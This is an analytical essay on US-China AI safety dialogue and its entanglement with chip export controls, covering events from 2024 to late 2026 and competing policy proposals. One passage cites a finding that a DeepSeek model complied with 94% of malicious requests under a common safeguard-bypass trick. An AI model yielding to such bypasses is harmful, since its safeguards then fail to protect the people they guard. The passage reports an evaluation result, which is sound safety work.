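| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen | Date set for the new rule to take effect |
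| 24 November 2026 | | China extends the suspension of its minerals ban |

### One session in Geneva

Chips came up at the first session of the AI talks, held in Geneva in May 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks in San Francisco in late 2023. Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent mainly diplomats. Keaten and Chan report in *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that the Americans raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions.

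The mismatch limited what the session could do, because technical experts can compare ways of testing a model only with people who do similar work. Diplomats were better placed to protest against export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) had revised less than six weeks earlier. But China went to Geneva despite those controls, and it does not seem to have made further talks conditional on lifting them.

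In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. On 2 December Washington published two new rules on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. It also added 140 organisations to its Entity List of foreign bodies that need a licence to receive American technology, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). Beijing retaliated with its minerals ban but did not retract the nuclear statement. It gave up nothing by keeping the statement, which involved no meetings to cancel or information to withhold, and presumably neither president wanted to let software make that decision.

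The United States and China never held a second round of AI talks. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) dates the standstill to the start of Trump's second term in early 2025, but eight months had already passed under Biden without another session, so the change of administration cannot fully explain it. Washington kept adding chip rules during those months. In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers for chip exports and which no administration ever enforced. The same month, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out extra checks for chip factories and packaging companies. These rules may have put Beijing off a second round, but the American election would have been reason enough for either side to wait.

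Beijing restricted exports of seven rare earths in April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, and widened the restrictions in October. The two presidents then agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, and China suspended its controls for a year. According to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, China's export controls helped make Washington back down. The AI talks might therefore survive a chip dispute, because Beijing could hurt Washington more by cutting off gallium exports than by cancelling the talks.

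### Chips and guardrails in Beijing

In January 2026 Washington set conditions for selling H200 chips to China. A share of the revenue had to go to the US government, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing. According to Fudan University, these conditions made China more worried about tampering and hidden backdoors.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and the two governments agreed to restart official AI talks. During the visit, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. Little besides the timing suggests that the US traded chips for talks. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that chip controls were "not a major topic of discussion". Trump first said that the subject had not come up, then said that it had. Ten days after the visit, Nvidia had still not delivered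 any H200s. Beijing was in no hurry to receive them, so it probably would not have agreed to talks in exchange for them.

Bessent also said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". If he is right, chip controls help make the talks possible by protecting that lead. The argument is convenient for an official who wants both tighter controls and safety talks, and it does not explain why the country behind should share anything. But it suggests Bessent saw no need to choose between the two.

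Fudan University describes chips as the most practical test of whether each side is sincere about AI dialogue. If Chinese officials share this view, an unexpected chip rule would also damage their trust in the safety talks.

Washington kept tightening controls during the summer. On 4 June China's Commerce Ministry objected to an American move to close "regulatory loopholes" in the chip industry, as Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) reports. Eight days later Washington issued the order that treated access to two Anthropic models as an export. The two governments still met on AI in September.

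### The September agreements

That meeting took place in New York on 20 September. It was apparently the first official AI session the two governments had announced since Geneva, 28 months earlier. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed both trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also describes the AI discussion as part of "consultations on economic and trade issues".

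Using the same negotiators for the AI and trade talks makes it easier to exchange a concession on one for a concession on the other. It also means that if a tariff dispute takes up an entire two-day meeting, or leads one side to cancel it, the AI discussion is lost too, even if neither government intended that.

Xi's visit to Washington later that week produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the two governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical passages from the two official texts. Both passages describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither mentions tests or evaluations. The White House said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council said "in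 November 2026", so it was due by the end of that month.

Two days later a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue "integral" to a stable relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). These are stock phrases, but they suggest that Beijing sees the talks as part of the wider relationship. If so, it could suspend them when it thinks the relationship has become unfair, and it certainly considers the chip controls unfair.

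The incident channel needs a good deal of work before either country could use it. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country warns the other. They would probably also need dedicated technical staff. In November The Straits Times reported that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" such a mechanism, which is weaker than the September promise to establish one.

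### From the speech to the summit

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit, that the two countries expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The quotation comes from *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, but Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives the same account of the speech and adds that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen.

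This seems to be the closest that any public statement by either government has come to an agreement on sharing evaluations, but it expressed only one side's expectation. "Best practices" could mean anything from general advice to a detailed guide to elicitation.

The rule on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad came six days later. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts its licence threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. In May, Washington had reportedly cleared each approved Chinese company to buy a hundred times that number. The two measures are consistent because both work through licences, and The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that officials will consider applications under the new rule case by case. Together, the measures show that Washington wanted to decide which Chinese companies got H200s and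 on what terms, rather than cut China off from them entirely.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that report their shipments. It can also apply to chips already in a foreign data centre. The owner needs American permission to start using them to give a Chinese company more computing power than the threshold allows, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

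According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the chip rule of 16 November and directed its release. The Treasury, which Bessent runs, had also spoken for the AI dialogue on 10 November, so the conflict between the two policies cannot have come from one office not knowing what another was doing. Bessent presumably thought that Beijing would tolerate both.

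Beijing protested through two ministries on 17 November, but neither statement threatened the AI talks. Guo called the rule "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary steps" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The Commerce Ministry said China would take countermeasures if Washington insisted on "going its own way" (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The ministry set no deadline and did not specify the countermeasures.

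Trump and Xi met two days later. The Chinese account, published by Xinhua, says Xi asked for closer coordination on AI risks and human control of AI, but it does not say that Trump agreed. It does record an agreement that the two countries will draw up an "action plan" for a stable relationship, without saying whether the plan will cover AI.

Bessent made the main American claim, that both presidents wanted humans involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. In Shenzhen, Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Trump's opposition would not rule out a bilateral exchange of test methods, but it makes a binding exchange less likely.

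Both governments' accounts mention human control, but neither mentions testing models before release. That was the only item directly about evaluations, and it had dropped out of their public statements within nine days. Officials may have discussed it privately. The chip rule may have pushed it off the agenda, or the details may never have been ready. Before the summit, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was just to start a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

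The American and Chinese militaries held talks during the same weeks. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another on maritime safety met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. China hosted the Shanghai meeting, which began two days after the chip rule, even though it had cancelled maritime safety talks in 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The meeting is better evidence than the AI dialogue that security talks can continue through a chip dispute, because its date, place and subject are known. Even so, the two militaries were progressing slowly on a memorandum about preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

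### Why Beijing held back

Beijing extended the suspension of its minerals ban, passing up an obvious chance to retaliate. On 1 December its Commerce Ministry was still complaining about US measures, including the remote-access rule and Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. There was still no public sign of the countermeasures the ministry had threatened.

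Analysts quoted by NDTV attribute this restraint to Beijing's interest in Trump himself. Garcia Herrero thinks Chinese officials blame the latest curbs on divisions within his administration, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with him. She also warns that new controls on rare earths would end the truce. William Yang of the International Crisis Group says Beijing expects pressure for stricter chip controls once the new US Congress takes office in January.

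The US government was divided over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power. American officials had been looking into whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China. Four agencies wanted to put it on a trade blacklist, but the Commerce Department had not done so, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*. A Chinese official who knew this might reasonably conclude that the chip rule that followed had more to do with disputes in Washington than with how the Americans would behave in a safety agreement.

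This makes November a poor test of whether the AI talks were insulated from the dispute over chips. If China had reinstated its minerals ban and still sent a delegation, it would have shown that it was treating the talks differently from everything else. But it seems not to have retaliated at all. Whatever kept gallium exports going may also have kept the talks going, and if so, the talks had no special protection.

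The events of December 2024 come a little closer to such a test, because Beijing retaliated over chips but did not disown the nuclear statement. However, no AI session was scheduled that it could have cancelled.

### Did Washington hold back chip controls for the talks?

A government can also delay chip controls to avoid spoiling a diplomatic meeting. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that Washington had frozen new technology controls to avoid upsetting trade talks and to help Trump secure a meeting with Xi. If the report is right, Washington did so when there were no official AI talks to protect.

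The November 2026 rule does not fit this pattern. Officials released it three days before the Shenzhen summit and scheduled it to take effect on the day of the meeting. If they had wanted to protect the summit, they could have waited another week. They may have wanted the rule in place before the presidents could bargain over it, though the Nvidia scandal explains the timing at least as well. The National Law Review calls the rule "long-awaited", but it could have been late for many reasons, including a quarrel between departments.

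Moves to ease chip controls have come closer to summits than moves to tighten them. Reports of the H200 approvals appeared during Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Four days after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump helped to reinstate Huang, who favours selling chips to China. Neither step was an AI safety concession, and no one has shown that either was made in exchange for one. Both could equally have served the trade truce or Nvidia's shareholders.

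Judging by events since 2025, chip controls therefore seem to affect the AI talks mostly through the trade truce and the two presidents' relationship. Because the talks appear to depend on both, a tariff could endanger them as much as a chip rule. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can handle disputes without the presidents. The AI dialogue still falls short of that standard, because nearly every step since May has come at a summit or in preparation for one.

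### Insulated, or too cheap to stop?

Officials risk little by meeting to exchange general views, so such meetings could easily continue through a chip dispute whether or not the two governments had agreed to protect them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the governments have agreed to protect their AI talks. If general meetings would continue 95% of the time with or without such an agreement, their survival should not change the observer's estimate. Now suppose the governments exchange detailed test methods, and that this exchange would survive a chip dispute 90% of the time with such an agreement but only 30% of the time without one. If the exchange survives, the observer should raise the estimate from 50% to 75%, since 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) is 0.75.

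Evidence that safety cooperation can be separated from competition over chips would be a scheduled exchange of sensitive information that goes ahead on time, and in as much detail as before, after Washington has tightened chip controls and Beijing has retaliated in another area.

| What happens after a chip measure | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| China retaliates on minerals, but detailed test methods still arrive on schedule | Insulation |
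| Meetings continue, but neither side has ever handed over anything sensitive | Talks too cheap to be worth stopping |
| The talks continue and China does not retaliate anywhere | General restraint, perhaps to save the truce |
| Detailed methods stop, but incident warnings continue | Payoff linkage, because leakage has become too costly |
| Incident warnings stop as well | Enforcement linkage, or a wider breakdown in relations |

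The public record of November 2026 fits both the second and third rows, so we can't tell from it which one applies. The last two rows depend on how much more a guide to elicitation leaks than a bare warning does. A government worried only about helping a rival would have little reason to stop sending bare warnings.

Outsiders may struggle to apply this test, since both governments would probably keep a sensitive exchange secret. A government could also keep attending the talks while quietly sending less useful material, and its partner might notice before anyone else did. Journalists and researchers could still look for signs that are easier to observe, such as named technical contacts, a published threshold for reporting incidents, and meetings held between summits.

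Several dates could put the talks under more strain. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and Reuters reports that the future of the tariff truce will probably depend on that meeting. The truce and the suspension of the minerals ban both expire in January. Data centres that already supply Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days after the rule takes effect to get a licence, which gives them until 17 February if it took effect on 19 November as planned. South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers have already suspended certain shipments to China, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*. But many Chinese developers may not lose rented computing power until February, so Beijing's patience in November shows little about what it will do then.

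## Should safety talks be kept apart from chips, traded for them or backed by pressure?

Leaving chips out of the talks looks like the most practical way to start a modest exchange on testing, because neither government would have to honor a major concession to the other. It would probably not produce an agreement that limits which models developers may release. The United States could try to get such an agreement by tightening chip controls or offering to loosen them. But tightening them might drive China away from the talks, and a deal that traded looser controls for safety commitments would be hard to enforce.

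### Keeping chips off the agenda

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, want American and Chinese technical experts to meet regularly, without the two governments trading concessions. The experts would compare ways to test for and reduce a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks and help with building weapons. They would not discuss export controls. The United States also would not use the meetings to press China to restrict its open-weight models, since Beijing would see that as a disguised attempt to hold back Chinese companies.

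Their precedent is the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. By their account, Biden and Xi negotiated only when and how to announce it, and neither made his restraint depend on the other's. Technical talks might lead to similar understandings. Limits on releasing AI models would have to wait until the two sides had rebuilt some trust.

Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank, also wants to keep conditions out of the talks, but he is mainly concerned with what each government does at home. Under what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each would make its own systems safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other did. Talking would help each learn how to do this and see what the other was doing. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions tend to assume there are none. American officials could not simply believe a Chinese official's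 claim that China tests for some danger, but they could usually tell from a detailed conversation whether the Chinese side had thought seriously about it.

Sheehan rules out offering chips in exchange for safety cooperation. Making AI safe takes sustained effort on a problem that keeps changing, and he doubts officials would make that effort if they saw it as a concession to a foreign government. He thinks Washington should walk away if Beijing only wants relief from chip controls.

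Without conditions, though, a government can take the other's best methods and offer only platitudes in return. Sheehan's approach avoids this problem only for material worth sharing even if nothing comes back. Suppose sharing a method makes China safer, which is worth 0.5 to the United States because accidents can spread, but leakage does 0.2 of harm. Washington then gains 0.3 even if Beijing sends nothing back. If leakage does 1 of harm instead, Washington loses 0.5 and should ask for something in return.

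The parallel approach therefore suits lessons from past incidents better than a detailed guide to elicitation. Sheehan concedes that the approach might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

Unofficial exchanges without political conditions have lasted well. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a runner-up in a student essay contest, describes a dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University that began in October 2019 and has held twelve rounds, through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president. Private foundations pay for it, and its main product is a glossary of AI terms that the two institutions last updated in January 2026. Such research rarely reaches policymakers, according to the essay. A glossary reveals nothing useful to a rival, so the dialogue's survival doesn't show that an exchange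 of sensitive tests would last.

### Widening the lead first

McGuire wants safety-only talks too, but he expects little from them until the United States is much further ahead. He argues that Beijing worries more about falling behind than about terrorists using AI, and that it sees safety talks as a way to get technology. Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise describes the Chinese delegates in Geneva as wanting export controls lifted. McGuire adds that leading Chinese military strategists call arms control a "struggle" and think great powers use it to protect their advantages.

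To change Beijing's mind, he writes, Washington could loosen its controls and hope that China behaves well, wait for an AI disaster as frightening as the Cuban Missile Crisis, or tighten the controls and extend the American lead to as much as two years. He prefers the last because China would then be afraid enough to welcome an agreement that put even modest limits on American AI. China would also be more likely to comply, because better American models could help detect cheating and make retaliation more frightening.

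The weak point in this plan is that a United States two years ahead would have less reason to accept limits on its own AI, yet McGuire expects those limits to attract Beijing. He mentions the hotline and the partial nuclear test ban that the superpowers agreed to in 1963, when the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. So a wide gap need not prevent an agreement. But McGuire credits both agreements to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis, and the superpowers agreed to limit long-range missiles only after the Soviet Union had largely caught up.

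Anthropic makes a related case in *2028* (2026), a policy memo it published during Trump's May visit to Beijing. It says tighter chip controls and action against distillation might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. If Chinese and American developers were level, both would feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. A wide lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules, and Anthropic thinks it would also make safety talks with China more productive.

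The memo gives evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. When American government testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a good reason to worry about Chinese models, but they don't show that a wider American lead would make those models safer. The side that is behind might take even fewer precautions if it fears losing.

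Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its advice. It competes with cheap Chinese models, and it asks Washington to restrict its rivals' access to chips, stop them from copying American models and promote American AI abroad. Researchers at Fudan University say the proposals in another Anthropic essay cannot be entirely separated from the company's commercial interests. According to another Fudan analysis, Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public days before it called for a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic may still be right about how much chip controls matter, but neither it nor a Chinese university is a neutral judge of the question.

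In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that a large American lead necessarily makes AI safer. He quotes Armstrong and colleagues in support, but the passage is about how many teams are racing, not how far ahead the leader is. His argument about timing is stronger. New general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, have taken decades to change economies and armies. If AI takes even ten years to do so, China will have time to build a chip industry that American controls cannot reach, and Washington will have used its leverage early.

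Ding also expects tighter controls to undermine cooperation, especially if governments come to rely on built-in features to check how developers use their chips. Beijing would hardly trust such features in chips from a country that was trying to cut off its chip supply. Ding accepts that the controls may be justified despite this harm, but he wants Anthropic to acknowledge it.

### Does pressure make the talks harder?

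Triolo, the consultant who also wrote about the incident channel, says Anthropic doesn't explain how safety cooperation would survive the diplomatic consequences of "sharper competitive denial". In a post quoted by the news site Domino Theory, he argues that blaming Chinese progress on theft and loopholes will make technical dialogue "harder, not easier".

McGuire replies that even tougher controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety", in remarks that MacCarthy and Schonander quote. So far neither government has called off the talks because of the November rule, but this is weak evidence against Triolo's view because so little is at stake in the talks.

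The repeated evaluation game shows how both men could be partly right. Sharing lasts in that game if the loss from leakage is at most 2.5δ − 0.5. The earlier δ of 0.72, which allowed for a 20% chance that the arrangement would lapse within a year, gives a limit of 1.3. If new chip controls raise that chance to 50%, δ falls to 0.45 and the limit to about 0.63.

The same controls might also reduce leakage. But with these invented figures, if they cut the harm to the United States from leakage only from 1 to 0.7, an exchange that would have lasted before the controls now fails. McGuire and Anthropic can answer Triolo only by showing that controls reduce the harm from leakage enough to make up for any reduction in how long the talks can be expected to last.

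It is also doubtful that talks are separate from chips if Washington tightens chip controls to change what Beijing will accept. McGuire's agenda for the talks would be much the same as MacCarthy and Schonander's, but they disagree about the purpose of the controls. MacCarthy and Schonander treat the controls as an independent policy that could succeed or fail whatever happened in the talks. McGuire treats them as the way Washington would eventually get a safety agreement, so under McGuire's approach only the agenda would be separate from chips.

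McGuire's plan relies on payoff linkage, since China would have more to gain from limits on American AI if it were further behind. It is not quite an enforcement linkage, because the United States would tighten export controls whether or not China had broken a safety promise. That also means China could not earn chips by cooperating. If American officials hinted that they might relax the controls in return for good conduct, China would have another reason to agree, but the two governments would then be bargaining over export controls.

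### Trading chips for safety

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and a colleague of McGuire's at the Council on Foreign Relations, would consider loosening chip controls as a "sweetener" for a safety pact. He supported the controls in early 2023. He told The Wire China that he changed his mind after an eight-day trip to China in 2026, where he had about 30 conversations on AI and found that people raised safety unprompted. He now thinks that the controls slow China without stopping it, and that the greater danger is criminals or terrorists getting hold of a powerful open-weight model.

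The pact he has in mind would require both governments to review models before release, much as drug regulators review medicines, and to keep the most powerful ones from becoming open-weight. He would not give up the controls unilaterally, but he thinks talks could start while the controls are still in place.

Mallaby acknowledges that thirty conversations on a book tour are weak evidence of what China's leaders would sign. His own Chinese translator warned him that few in the Communist Party wanted to do anything but accelerate AI development. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor at Harvard, told him that a treaty on AI would be harder to write than one on nuclear weapons, because civilian and dangerous uses are harder to tell apart. McGuire objects that chip controls will matter more as models need more computing power, so Washington would be trading away its advantage just as it became more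 valuable.

Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett made the economic case for this kind of trade in 1979. They described how linking issues can make an agreement possible when each deal alone would benefit only one side. Each country accepts a loss on one issue in return for a larger gain on the other, so neither needs a cash payment. The numbers in the invented example below are gains or losses compared with no deal.

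| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Safety pact alone | +4 | −1 |
| Looser chip controls alone | −2 | +3 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 |

China would reject the pact alone and the United States would reject looser controls alone, but both would gain from accepting the two together. This assumes that each country's payoff from the package is the sum of its payoffs from the two parts. If extra chips also helped Chinese developers exploit what they learned from American testers, and this lowered the American payoff by a further 2.5, to −0.5, the United States would refuse the package.

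The trade also fails if China values the chips at only 0.5, because its total is then −0.5. A trade is possible only if Beijing wants the chips more than Washington fears their sale. This is a difficulty for Mallaby's argument, because if the controls do less to hold China back, Washington loses less by loosening them, but Beijing should also offer less in return.

Beijing may already want less chip relief in return for safety cooperation. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes the absence of chip controls from the May summit partly to China's "reduced urgency" to win relief as it becomes more self-sufficient. Chinese suppliers made more than 41% of the AI accelerator chips shipped in China in 2025, according to Fudan University. Trump is not offering the best chips either, and suggested in November that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could go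 to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

James Sebenius pointed out in 1983 that negotiators can also make a deal possible by changing which issues are in it. If China no longer wanted the chips much, Washington could instead offer a tariff cut worth 1.5 to China, at a loss of 0.5 to the United States. The United States would then gain 3.5 from the whole deal and China 0.5. Adding an issue can also ruin a deal, for instance by bringing in a lobby that can block the whole package.

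### Why a promise of safety is hard to buy

A deal that benefits both sides at the start may still fail later. Once China has received the chips, Washington cannot take them back, but China would have to keep its safety promises for years. This is a *commitment problem*, in which one side doubts that the other will still want to keep its word after it has received its share of the deal.

Suppose China's loss of 1 from the pact in the table is spread over five years, at 0.2 a year. If Washington delivers all the chips on the day of signing, China keeps its gain of 3 whatever it does next and loses 0.2 for each further year it complies. It would continue only if it valued the pact for its own sake or feared some other punishment. Washington can foresee this, so it would probably not sign.

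Delivering the chips in instalments helps. Washington could release one fifth after each year in which China complied. Each delivery would be worth 0.6 to China, so China would gain 0.4 a year by complying. But China would have to trust Washington. After a year of Chinese compliance worth 0.8 to the United States, Washington would be 0.4 better off if it kept the chips. In the final year it would lose nothing by doing so, and if China expected this, it would have no reason to comply that year. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier year.

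If the deal has no fixed end, Washington gains 0.4 a year by delivering, or 0.8 once by cheating. It will keep delivering only if 0.4/(1 − δ) is at least 0.8, where δ is the value it places on a gain next year relative to the same gain this year. That requires a δ of at least 0.5, so Washington must value next year's gain at least half as much as this year's.

China has reasons to doubt that Washington is this reliable. Trump has about two years left in office, and the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. The economist Guo Shan told CNA that Trump had less room to keep his promises after the elections. A later administration could also stop the deliveries by rewriting the export rules.

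Renting out computing power might solve the problem of recalling chips, because an American supplier can cut off a customer who breaks an agreement. The customer would keep any model it had already trained but would need new capacity for the next one. The November rule gives Washington the licensing power to make such an offer. However, the supplier's ability to cut off access also makes renting less attractive to Beijing. Fudan University says that China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies that it considers unstable or beyond its control.

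The commitment problem also depends on what China gives in return. China could hand over a testing method as it received a shipment of chips, and neither side could take anything back. But most of what Mallaby wants, such as keeping future models from becoming open-weight, would take years to deliver.

### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Chinese officials object strongly to the chip controls but have not publicly made easing them a condition for safety talks. On 28 September, the Foreign Ministry said it was willing to keep up the AI dialogue and set no condition about chips, according to Xinhua. After the November rule, its spokesperson accused Washington of overstretching national security and of "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning applying American law abroad (*US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026)). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures but also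 asked to settle the matter through consultation (The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*).

Six days later a reporter asked whether Beijing was negotiating to buy the less advanced chips that Trump was willing to sell. The spokesperson neither offered a trade nor ruled one out, saying only that China had already made its position on export controls clear (Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*).

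Beijing also seems to want a wider agenda than McGuire's. Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, said in October that the two countries should guard against risks and also discuss global rules and standards that would help AI promote "common prosperity" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). It would be hard to discuss prosperity without discussing access to technology. Xi's comment at Shenzhen came closer to keeping safety talks apart from other disputes. According to NDTV, he said that disagreements the two sides could not resolve at once "should be managed constructively" to prevent escalation.

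China uses safety to justify its own technology controls. In October it proposed to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, saying it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The restrictions could cover models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Some of the leading Chinese open-weight models are that large, and American testers could lose their easy access to them if Beijing applied the rule.

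Chinese scholars say more about how the issues connect. Xiao Qian, deputy director of an international security centre at Tsinghua University, wrote before the May summit that not every part of AI governance should be viewed as "technological containment" (Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*). She was criticising Washington's approach, but her point applies equally to anyone in Beijing who dismisses safety talks as a trick to hold China back.

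In September, Xiao was more specific in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). She proposes a joint technical group that would meet regularly and discuss, among other things, how to evaluate models before release. She asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a round of talks, but she does not ask Washington to lift its controls first. She also criticises Beijing for not publicly setting out a clear agenda. By her standard, the November rule was badly timed, since it came three days before the summit and in the month when the next round was due.

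The researchers at Fudan University are more suspicious of American motives. They see Bessent's plan to put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and spread them worldwide as a bid to control global rules. They also say China is unlikely to accept conditional licences as a substitute for fair market access. Yet they too expect gradual, technical talks on chips instead of a single large concession, and they support safety cooperation in the meantime.

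Tsinghua and Fudan are state universities, so their scholars probably have limited freedom to contradict the government. But they do not speak for it, and Xiao's request for a pause before talks is not an official demand.

### What each position assumes

The proposals rest on different assumptions about leakage, patience and the effects of an American lead. The table states these assumptions more bluntly than the proposals' supporters might.

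| Position | Leakage | Patience needed | Effect of an American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep chips off the agenda (MacCarthy and Schonander) | Low for technical best practices | Little, since nobody makes a binding promise | Talks can work with or without it |
| Act in parallel (Sheehan) | Manageable if experts choose carefully what to share | Little, since each side acts for its own reasons | Helpful but not guaranteed, and China may have things to teach |
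| Back talks with pressure (McGuire, Anthropic) | High while China is close behind | A good deal, since the lead must grow before the benefits arrive | Makes the leader more careful or the follower more willing to agree |
| Trade chips for safety (Mallaby) | Less worrying than criminals with open-weight models | The most, since both must deliver for years | Too small to justify refusing any compromise |
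| Pause new restrictions before talks (Xiao) | Manageable in a joint technical group | Some, since each side must hold back before every round | Seeking it through new restrictions erodes the trust that talks need |

The assumptions behind the two separate approaches are reasonable for an exchange of general testing practices. They become less reasonable as the material gets more sensitive, because leakage depends on chips whether or not the talks cover them.

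McGuire and Mallaby disagree mainly about facts that neither can establish yet. If controls can extend the American lead to two years, and China would respond by negotiating, pressure may work. If China stays six months behind no matter what Washington does, the controls do little except reduce goodwill in the talks, and trading them away looks better. But China would then have less reason to make concessions to get them lifted.

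Xiao's proposal is easier to try. Washington could hold back new chip rules for a few weeks before a round of talks, keep all existing controls, and see whether China sends technical experts with something specific to discuss.
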